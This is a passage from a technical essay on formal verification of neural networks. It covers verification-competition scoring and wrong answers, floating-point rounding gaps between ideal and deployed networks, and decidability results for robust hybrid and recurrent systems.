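A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. Suppose a tool submits x = 0 as a counterexample for the network N, whose computed output there is about 0.46212. With c = 0.462, the violation is real. With c = 0.47, the tool loses 150 points. With c = 0.4622, the property is true, but the margin is only about 0.00008, so the tool still earns 10 points, as does a tool that proves the property.

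The rule gives a tool no reason to resolve a margin below 10⁻⁴ when the property holds. This is sensible for a contest because it avoids penalising tools for small differences between their arithmetic and the organisers'. But the tolerance is the same for every network, whether its outputs range over thousandths or thousands. Ladner and colleagues also acknowledge that the reference run is itself subject to rounding. A counterexample extremely close to the threshold could pass in one version of the software and fail in another, so fixing the version makes the verdict repeatable, but the verdict still depends on the software.

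### Wrong answers and their causes

Rounding and tolerances cause wrong answers near the boundary. Troxell and colleagues set the tested radius to 0.999 times the critical radius, so that no violation existed, but several verifiers still answered "violated". They attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances. The optimisation program that finds the critical radius also works with rounded numbers, so the correct answers to the closest queries depend on its accuracy.

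Tests at radii above the critical one also revealed a programming error in a popular verifier. It mishandled requirements joined by "or" and reported networks as robust when they were not. The developers have since fixed the error. This kind of error is more dangerous because it produces a false proof instead of a false alarm and isn't limited to small margins.

The main track of the 2026 competition recorded 1,135 wrong answers or missing counterexamples. Agate, a new tool, accounts for 955 of them, which its developer blames on a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT and nnenum account for 94 and 58, mostly on one benchmark of sentence classifiers. SobolBox, which estimates a network's range of outputs by sampling, accounts for two, and its developer states that its "holds" answers are not sound. The competition counts wrong verdicts and invalid or missing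 counterexamples together, so one cannot tell from these totals whether rounding was to blame. The winner had one error. Vibecheck, which came second and was written largely with an AI coding assistant, had none.

These counts include only errors that someone could expose. If no tool finds a counterexample, a tool that wrongly answers "holds" still earns full points. In a benchmark of 200 queries about small vision transformers, the tool ACT answered "holds" to all 200, while the next best tool managed 123. ACT may have been better, but the proposers had removed most queries with findable counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound tools. Transformers use softmax, which is built from exponentials, so the exact questions about them resemble those about sigmoid networks.

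A better test plants the errors in advance. *SoundnessBench* (2024) trains networks to misclassify chosen inputs and classify most others correctly, so that the usual search methods miss the planted counterexamples. A tool that answers "holds" for a region containing one is certainly wrong. The benchmark has 26 networks, some with sigmoid or tanh units, and 206 planted counterexamples. The version in the 2026 competition had 60 queries about two ReLU networks. On these, α,β-CROWN found 45 violations and made its one error, while NeuralSAT found 13 and made eight errors.

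### The ideal network and the deployed program

Even a flawless verifier usually proves properties of the ideal network, which computes with real numbers, but the deployed program rounds after almost every operation. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier theoretically sound if its proofs are correct for the ideal network and practically sound if they are correct for the deployed program. They argue that none of the leading verifiers they know of is practically sound.

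The order of operations affects the result, as does the precision. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when the computer works from left to right, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. If the computer subtracts first, the result is 1. Computers that split a sum among many processors may add its terms in a different order on each run. There are more than 34 million ways to group the additions in a sum of ten terms.

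Outward rounding in the verifier does not solve this. If the verifier adds the three numbers in the order that gives 1, its interval contains only 1, the correct real sum, but a device that uses the other order outputs 0. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help either, since it would still give only the real sum.

Unlike the ideal network, the deployed program accepts only finitely many inputs, so trying them all decides every property, including exact ties, without any conjecture. If the order of operations can vary, the check must also cover every possible order, but there are finitely many of those too. For N, there are about two billion 32-bit inputs between −2 and 2, which a computer can check quickly. With two inputs there are about 5 × 10¹⁸ combinations, and for an image there are far too many to try. Practical verification therefore needs a bound on the difference between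 the deployed program and the ideal network.

### A margin of 10⁻³ and a margin of 10⁻⁸

A 32-bit number has 24 significant binary digits, so rounding to the nearest one changes a number by at most 2⁻²⁴ of its size, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Suppose that the program computes each sigmoid as 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is x + 1 or x − 1, and that its exponential function has a relative error of at most 2⁻²³. The largest effects on one sigmoid are roughly as follows.

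| Step | Largest effect on σ(z) |
|---|---|
| Rounding z | 2⁻²⁵ |
| Computing e^(−z) | 2⁻²⁵ |
| Adding 1 | 2⁻²⁴ |
| Dividing | 2⁻²⁵ |

For example, z is at most 3 in absolute value, so rounding changes it by at most 2⁻²³. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so its value changes by at most 2⁻²⁵ as a result. The four effects add up to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. With two sigmoids and a final subtraction, the computed output differs from N(x) by at most about 3.1 × 10⁻⁷.

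If the threshold is 10⁻³ above M, the margin is more than 3,000 times this error. The deployed program's output therefore also stays below the threshold, whatever the individual rounding errors are.

If the threshold is 10⁻⁸ above M, the margin is about 30 times smaller than the possible error, so the proof no longer covers the device, and the device does fail. M is about 0.462117157 and the threshold is about 0.462117167, but 32-bit numbers of this size are about 3 × 10⁻⁸ apart, and the nearest one to both is 0.462117165. If the program rounds each sigmoid to the nearest 32-bit number, its output at x = 0 is exactly this number, which is also the stored threshold. The program's output is therefore not below the threshold, although the ideal network's output is.

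In 64-bit arithmetic, a similar calculation gives an error of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, so a margin of 10⁻⁸ is ample. Whether a margin is large enough therefore depends on the device.

A margin of 10⁻³ is not always safe either. When a computer adds products of weights and inputs, the rounding error is at most roughly

number of terms × 2⁻²⁴ × sum of the terms' absolute values.

For a unit with 1,000 inputs, if the absolute values of the products of weights and inputs add up to 10, the worst-case rounding error is about 0.0006. Later layers can multiply this error, just as they multiplied a solver's tolerance at each neuron. Actual errors are usually much smaller because many cancel, but a proof cannot rely on cancellation.

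### Exploitable rounding

Szász and colleagues show that a network designed with rounding in mind can make the difference much larger. They built networks whose behaviour depends on the precision or the order of operations in the program that runs them. All the verifiers they tested failed to bound what these networks do once deployed. They also cite work showing that changing only the order of operations can produce misclassified inputs.

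These networks show that a comfortable margin for the ideal network is not enough without a bound on the rounding error, though they are no evidence that ordinary training leads to large rounding errors. The formula above gives a large error bound when a sum contains huge terms that cancel. For 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, the bound is about 6, although the true sum is 1. An engineer who computed such a bound would know that the proof about the ideal network does not apply to the network run with rounding. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, in which the rounding error can have a known bound, as a possible route to practically sound verification.

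### Whether boundary cases are harmless on a device

If M equals c, a tiny rounding error can determine whether the deployed network reaches c, so an exact answer may be of little use to an engineer, even if Schanuel's conjecture guarantees one.

This is a good argument against spending effort on exact touches, but it applies equally to every margin below the rounding error. Cell-splitting can prove a property with a margin of 10⁻⁸, but in the 32-bit example that proof is just as useless as deciding an exact touch. If E bounds the rounding error, the practical dividing line is a margin of E rather than zero.

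An engineer can account for the rounding error bound E by proving N(x) < c − E instead of N(x) < c. A δ-complete solver terminates even if c − E equals the network's maximum M. If it returns "unsatisfiable", the deployed output stays below c. If it returns "δ-satisfiable", M is at least c − E − δ, so the property either fails or holds with a margin of at most E + δ.

Some properties with zero margin still hold after rounding, so boundary cases can't all be dismissed. The earlier controller outputs −2·tanh(3x) for x between 0 and 1, and its output must be at most 0. The output reaches 0 at x = 0, so the margin is zero. Ordinary rounding never turns a positive number into a negative one, so the computed value of 3x is at least 0. If the program's tanh function never returns a negative number for such an input, multiplying by −2 gives at most 0, and the property holds on the device at every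 precision. This proof uses the signs of the program's intermediate results instead of an error bound.

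## Where undecidability remains for robust systems

A controller evaluates its network repeatedly, and each output affects the next input. A recurrent network also updates its state at every step. If engineers fix the number of steps in advance, the earlier methods still apply, because twenty steps of a network N compute N(N(…N(x)…)), which is a deeper network. But many safety requirements rule out an event however long the system runs.

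Without a time limit, exact verification of sigmoid networks is undecidable, whatever the answer to Tarski's question. Algorithms can still settle many robust cases, but decidability depends on what the noise can disturb and whether the state stays in a bounded region.

### Why unlimited time is different

A recurrent network with a single unit can store one bit by replacing its state x with tanh(2x) at every step. Positive states move towards 0.9575, negative states move towards −0.9575, and a state of exactly 0 stays there.

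Suppose the unit starts at 0 and the claim is that its state always stays below 0.5. The claim is true, and the state never comes close to 0.5. For any fixed number of steps, the claim is also robust. But if a disturbance adds 10⁻⁹ at every step, the error roughly doubles each time, and the state passes 0.5 at step 30. A disturbance a thousand times smaller delays this by only about ten steps. However small the disturbance is, the state eventually passes 0.5, so the claim about unlimited time is a boundary case.

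For a single evaluation on a closed box, every true claim of the form "below c" is robust. The example shows that this guarantee fails over unlimited time. Each step tolerates some disturbance, but the amount can shrink towards zero as the steps go on.

If the unit computes tanh(x/2) instead, each step at least halves the earlier errors, so disturbances of size ε add up to at most 2ε.

The second difference is computing power. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has finitely many rules and an unlimited tape of symbols. A network can store the whole tape in the digits of one number. For example, it can write the symbols 0 and 1 as the digits 1 and 3 in base 4. It can then remove a symbol by multiplying by 4 and subtracting the first digit, or insert one by dividing by 4 and adding a new first digit.

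Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag used this idea to simulate Turing machines with recurrent networks of piecewise linear units. In 1996, Joe Kilian and Siegelmann proved that recurrent networks of sigmoid units can do the same if there is no noise. A unit can be made to pass a threshold when the simulated machine halts, so an algorithm that could always tell whether a unit ever passes a threshold would solve the halting problem.

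Removing a symbol multiplies any error in the digit encoding by 4, so an error of 10⁻⁹ grows to about 0.27 after fourteen removals, which is enough to change a digit. Asarin and Bouajjani (2001), in *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems*, describe a "folklore conjecture" that undecidability comes from such sensitivity to error and never occurs in real systems.

### Robustness enters through hybrid systems

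Researchers first made the conjecture precise for hybrid systems, the kind of model that Verisig uses. The standard example is a thermostat. The one in *Foundations of the Automatic Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ratschan, 2017) turns the heating on at 19 degrees or below and off at 21 or above. If the room starts at 20 degrees, the temperature never exceeds 21. This claim is a boundary case, because a sensor that switches at 21.01 would make it false. The claim that the temperature never exceeds 22 is robust.

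*Analysis of hybrid systems* (Fränzle, 1999) proposes a method for proving the safety of hybrid systems with linear or polynomial rules. The method can fail only when safety depends on the complete absence of noise, and Fränzle argues that such cases are unlikely in real systems. He also shows that safety becomes fully decidable if one ignores low-probability effects of noise.

Ratschan extended the approach to nonlinear systems. The result in *Safety Verification of Non-linear Hybrid Systems is Quasi-semidecidable* (Ratschan, 2010) guarantees an answer only for robustly safe systems. Ratschan's later journal article, *Safety verification of non-linear hybrid systems is quasi-decidable*, gives an algorithm that stops on every robust instance, safe or unsafe. Here the perturbation is a small change to the hybrid system itself. The result covers a very general class of systems and treats time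 as continuous.

A finite computation can prove a claim about infinitely many steps by dividing the states into finitely many regions. The program draws an arrow from one region to another unless it can rule out a move between them. If no path of arrows leads from the starting states to the unsafe ones, the system is safe forever. Otherwise, the program divides the regions further and tries again. *Termination Analysis of Safety Verification for Non-linear Robust Hybrid Systems* proves that such a procedure terminates on robustly safe nonlinear systems.

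For the unit tanh(x/2) starting at 0, one region is enough. The interval [−0.1, 0.1] maps into [−0.05, 0.05], so even with noise of 0.04 the state stays within [−0.1, 0.1], and the only arrow leads back to the same region. For tanh(2x), an interval around 0 maps to one almost twice as wide, so arrows lead outwards from region to region until they reach 0.5, however small the regions are.

*Approximated Symbolic Computations* (2013) does not assume that well-designed systems are robust, because robust models are not a natural way to describe systems with several stable states. For example, if the one-bit memory can start anywhere between −1 and 1, it can start at 0, where the slightest noise decides which bit it will store.

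### Noise that adds behaviour

Asarin and Bouajjani study several kinds of system, including maps that are linear on each of finitely many pieces of a bounded region. They let noise move the state by up to ε in any direction at every step. A target is reachable in the limit if the noisy system can reach it for every positive ε. Noise can only add behaviour, so every target the exact system reaches is also reachable in the limit.

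The algorithm cuts the region into cubes of width δ and draws an arrow from one cube to another if some point of the first can land within δ of the second. If the graph has no path to the target, the system cannot reach the target under noise below δ. Conversely, noise of size Cδ is enough for the system to follow every arrow, where C is a constant that depends on the dimension and on the steepness of the map. So if the target is not reachable in the limit as the noise goes to zero, a fine enough graph proves it.

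No algorithm can always confirm that a target is reachable in the limit, meaning reachable under every positive noise level. Asarin and Bouajjani prove this by taking a map that simulates a Turing machine and adding a height, which starts at 2. The target requires a height of at most 1. Without noise, the height never changes. With noise ε, it can fall by ε at each step, so it reaches the target after about 1/ε steps if the simulation is still running. If the machine stops after T steps, sufficiently small noise cannot lower the height to 1 in that time. The target is therefore reachable in the limit exactly when the machine runs for ever, which no algorithm can always confirm.

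Even reachability under arbitrarily small noise is undecidable in general, because every exact simulation of a Turing machine yields a noisy system whose behaviour is just as hard to predict. For robust systems, reachability can be decided by running two searches together. One follows the exact system until it reaches the target, and the other builds finer and finer graphs of the system until one has no path to the target. Neither search always stops on its own, but one of them must stop if the exact answer agrees with the answer as the noise shrinks to zero.

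The same argument works for a sigmoid network whose state stays in a bounded box. Interval bounds determine which arrows to draw, and approximation can confirm that the state reaches the target if the target is an open set, such as all states above 0.5.

No program can test beforehand whether the exact and noisy systems give the same answer. If one could, it would run both searches to settle reachability whenever the answers agree. If they disagree, the target must be unreachable in the exact system, because adding noise never makes a reachable target unreachable. The program could therefore decide exact reachability in every case, which is impossible for these maps.

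Asarin and Bouajjani also define noise for Turing machines, as arbitrary changes to the tape more than n cells from the machine's reading position. With this noise, a machine can use only 2n + 1 cells at a time, so it behaves like a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Every machine that always stops uses only finitely many cells on each input, so changes far enough away do not affect it, and it is robust in this sense.

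### Timing errors that remove behaviour

The year before, Henzinger and Raskin (2000) had published *Robust Undecidability of Timed and Hybrid Systems*, which seems to contradict these positive results. They study rectangular automata, hybrid systems in which each variable's rate of change may take any value in a given interval. Earlier undecidability proofs encoded a computation as a single run with exact timing, so the slightest change to the timing broke the encoding.

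Henzinger and Raskin count a state as reachable only if a "tube" of runs reaches it. If a tube contains a run, it also contains all runs that have the same events in the same order at slightly different times. A state that can be reached only by an isolated run with perfect timing therefore doesn't count as reachable.

The proof then encodes a machine with two counters, which is as powerful as a Turing machine, using ranges of delays instead of exact delays. A counter value of 0 corresponds to a delay between 1/2 and 1. To add 1, the automaton halves both ends of the current range and chooses a new range strictly between them. The range for the value 30 is therefore less than a billionth of a time unit wide. Every computation that stops uses only finitely many ranges, so it tolerates some timing error. Because the size of that error is not fixed in advance, the automaton can always use narrower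 ranges to represent larger numbers. Robust reachability is therefore undecidable.

The result is compatible with the positive results because Henzinger and Raskin do not assume that safety is robust. If the counter machine stops, the automaton reaches its target robustly. If the machine runs forever, the target is unreachable, but this may depend on the automaton enforcing arbitrarily narrow ranges. Noise of a fixed size could push events out of those ranges and corrupt the counters. The guarantees for Fränzle's method and the two parallel searches do not cover such systems.

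| | Asarin and Bouajjani | Henzinger and Raskin |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | The state, at every step | The times of events |
| Effect on reachable states | Adds some | Removes some |
| Question about perturbed behaviour, for all systems | Undecidable | Undecidable for rectangular automata |
| Question restricted to robust systems | Decidable | Not considered |

Henzinger and Raskin call their result a "serious blow" to automatic analysis. That description is fair if engineers hope an imprecise model will make every question decidable, but the result is less damaging if they only need answers about systems that remain safe under noise.

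### Fixed noise and finite memory

Noise of a known size has a stronger effect than noise that may be arbitrarily small. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1996 that any fixed amount of noise, however small, reduces a broad class of analog computers, including recurrent neural networks, to the power of finite automata. A bounded state can hold only finitely many values that remain distinguishable under such noise, so the network cannot store an unlimited tape in the digits of its state.

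A noisy network can still store a limited amount of information. If the unit tanh(2x) starts at 0.5, noise of up to 0.26 at every step can never push its state below 0.44, so the bit it stores is never lost. Gaussian noise has no upper limit and will eventually flip the bit. Maass and Sontag later proved that networks with Gaussian noise cannot even do everything that finite automata can.

For a known noise level ε, Asarin and Bouajjani's graph gives an answer in one attempt. If the graph has no path to the unsafe states, the system is safe under noise ε. If it has such a path, the system is unsafe under noise Cε. For tanh(2x), C is 4. A δ-complete solver has a similar gap between its two answers, but the graph's answer covers unlimited time.

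The graph can be far too large to use. Ten tanh units with a noise level of 0.01 already need 200¹⁰ cubes, or about 10²³.

### Deciding whether a state escapes

*Deciding Robust Instances of an Escape Problem for Dynamical Systems in Euclidean Space* (Neumann, 2025) gives the most general recent result for systems that run in steps. Given a continuous function f, a closed set A and a starting point x₀ in A, the problem is to decide whether repeatedly applying f ever takes x₀ outside A. If it does, the point escapes, and otherwise it is trapped. For a closed-loop system, f combines the controller with the motion of the vehicle, and A is the set of safe states.

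The algorithm receives f, A and x₀ as better and better approximations, not as formulas. An instance is robust if the answer stays the same for all sufficiently close functions, sets and starting points. An escape takes finitely many steps and ends a positive distance from A, so every escaping instance is robust and only trapped instances can be boundary cases.

The algorithm looks for two kinds of proof while it refines its approximations:

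- It computes regions that contain the successive states. If one region lies entirely outside A, the point escapes.
- It looks for a finite union of small cubes inside A that contains the states and that f maps into itself. If it finds one, the point is trapped.

The second proof is an invariant, like the sets in the earlier discussion of controllers, but the algorithm finds it without an engineer's help. Neumann proved that the algorithm is never wrong and stops on every robust instance. No correct algorithm that uses only approximations can settle any others.

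The proof uses robust invariants, which are closed and bounded sets that f maps into their interior. If the unit tanh(2x) starts at 0.5 and must stay between 0.3 and 1.2, the interval from 0.4 to 1.1 is a robust invariant, because f maps it into the interval from 0.66 to 0.98. If the unit starts at 0 and must stay between −0.5 and 0.5, there is no robust invariant, because f maps every interval around 0 within these limits to a wider one.

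Suppose no robust invariant protects the starting point and A is bounded. Neumann works backwards from the edge of A. Some states lie within a small step of leaving, others within a small step of those, and so on. Because A is bounded, finitely many repetitions lead back to the start. A small change to f near each state in this chain then joins the steps into a path out of A, so the trapped instance was not robust.

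Neumann also proves that an arbitrarily small change can turn any boundary case into a robustly trapped instance, and that another can make the point escape. If A is not the whole space, changes to f alone are enough for an escape, so knowing A and x₀ exactly would not rule one out.

Whether a claim is robust also depends on which changes are allowed. Neumann lets f change into any nearby continuous function. If only the weight 2 in tanh(2x) may change, a unit that starts at 0 always stays there, because tanh(0) is 0 whatever the weight. The claim that the unit stays at 0 is then robust, but the algorithm still never stops. A method designed for weight changes could settle more cases.

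For some restricted families, this loss depends on an open conjecture. Neumann applies the algorithm to the Mandelbrot set, the set of complex numbers c for which repeatedly applying z² + c, starting from z = 0, gives a bounded sequence. The algorithm settles every case that is robust under changes to c if and only if the long-standing hyperbolicity conjecture about these maps is true.

### Searching for a function that proves stability

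Unlike the escape problem, which concerns a single starting point, stability concerns all states near an equilibrium. One can prove stability with a Lyapunov function, but must first find one. In *Deciding Predicate Logical Theories of Real-Valued Functions*, Ratschan (2026) treats the unknown function as a variable in a logical formula, which may also contain its derivatives.

The problem is decidable if the formula has no quantifiers over real numbers and uses only addition and multiplication, because such a formula restricts the function at only finitely many points. For instance, X(t) ≥ 1 and X(t + 1)² ≤ 1 restrict X only at t and t + 1, and some smooth function takes suitable values at both points.

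Conditions on a Lyapunov function must hold at every state in a region, so they need the quantifier "for all", and the general problem becomes undecidable. Ratschan proves that an algorithm can still detect every formula with a robust solution, meaning one that remains a solution when its values change slightly. On a bounded region, a search can succeed because some polynomial with rational coefficients is close enough to the robust solution to be a solution itself, and Tarski's algorithm can check each candidate. Ratschan proves a similar result for formulas that contain computable functions such as sine, using a different definition of robustness.

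Asymptotic stability is therefore semi-decidable for polynomial differential equations, even though such equations can simulate Turing machines. If a system is stable, the algorithm eventually confirms it. Ratschan does not claim that the procedures are efficient.

This consequence does not carry over automatically to controllers with tanh units. Introducing h = tanh(x) turns the stable system ẋ = −tanh(x) into the polynomial system

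ẋ = −h, ḣ = −h(1 − h²).

But the new system also contains states in which h is not tanh(x). Every state with h = 0 is an equilibrium, whatever the value of x, so the enlarged system is not asymptotically stable, although the original one is.

### What each positive result assumes

The table lists what may change and how long the system may run.

| Result | Time | What may change slightly | What the algorithm settles |
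|---|---|---|---|
| Cell-splitting on repeated evaluations | Fixed number of steps | The final output | Every robust threshold property |
| Fränzle, polynomial hybrid systems | Unlimited | The system's behaviour, through noise | Safety, unless it depends on having no noise |
| Ratschan, nonlinear hybrid systems | Unlimited | The hybrid system | Every robust instance |
| Asarin and Bouajjani | Unlimited | The state, at every step | Reachability that arbitrarily small noise does not change |
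| Neumann | Unlimited | The function, the set and the start | Every robust instance |
| Ratschan, unknown functions | Unlimited | The values of the unknown function | Formulas with a robust solution |

Asarin and Bouajjani also require the state to be bounded, because finitely many cubes of a given size cannot cover an unbounded region. Neumann allows unbounded sets, but then the algorithm fails on some very simple trapped instances because they are not robust. For example, if x starts at 1 and doubles at every step, it never becomes negative, but the algorithm never proves this. Under Neumann's definition, a small perturbation can change the function a lot at points far from the origin, which could send a very large x below zero.

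Rescaling can sometimes fix this. Neumann replaces x by x/(1 + |x|), which maps the whole line into the interval between −1 and 1. Doubling then becomes 2x/(1 + |x|), and the starting point becomes 1/2. This function maps the interval from 1/4 to 2 into the interval from 0.4 to about 1.33, so the first interval is a robust invariant and the algorithm stops. Neumann proves that a similar rescaling preserves robustness for all invertible linear maps with a constant term, when the safe set has flat sides.

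A recurrent network made only of tanh units needs no rescaling, since its state always stays between −1 and 1. When a network controls a vehicle, its commands are bounded in the same way, but the vehicle's position can still grow without limit. For example, a constant command of 0.1 metres per step is within the range of tanh and eventually moves the vehicle any distance from its start.
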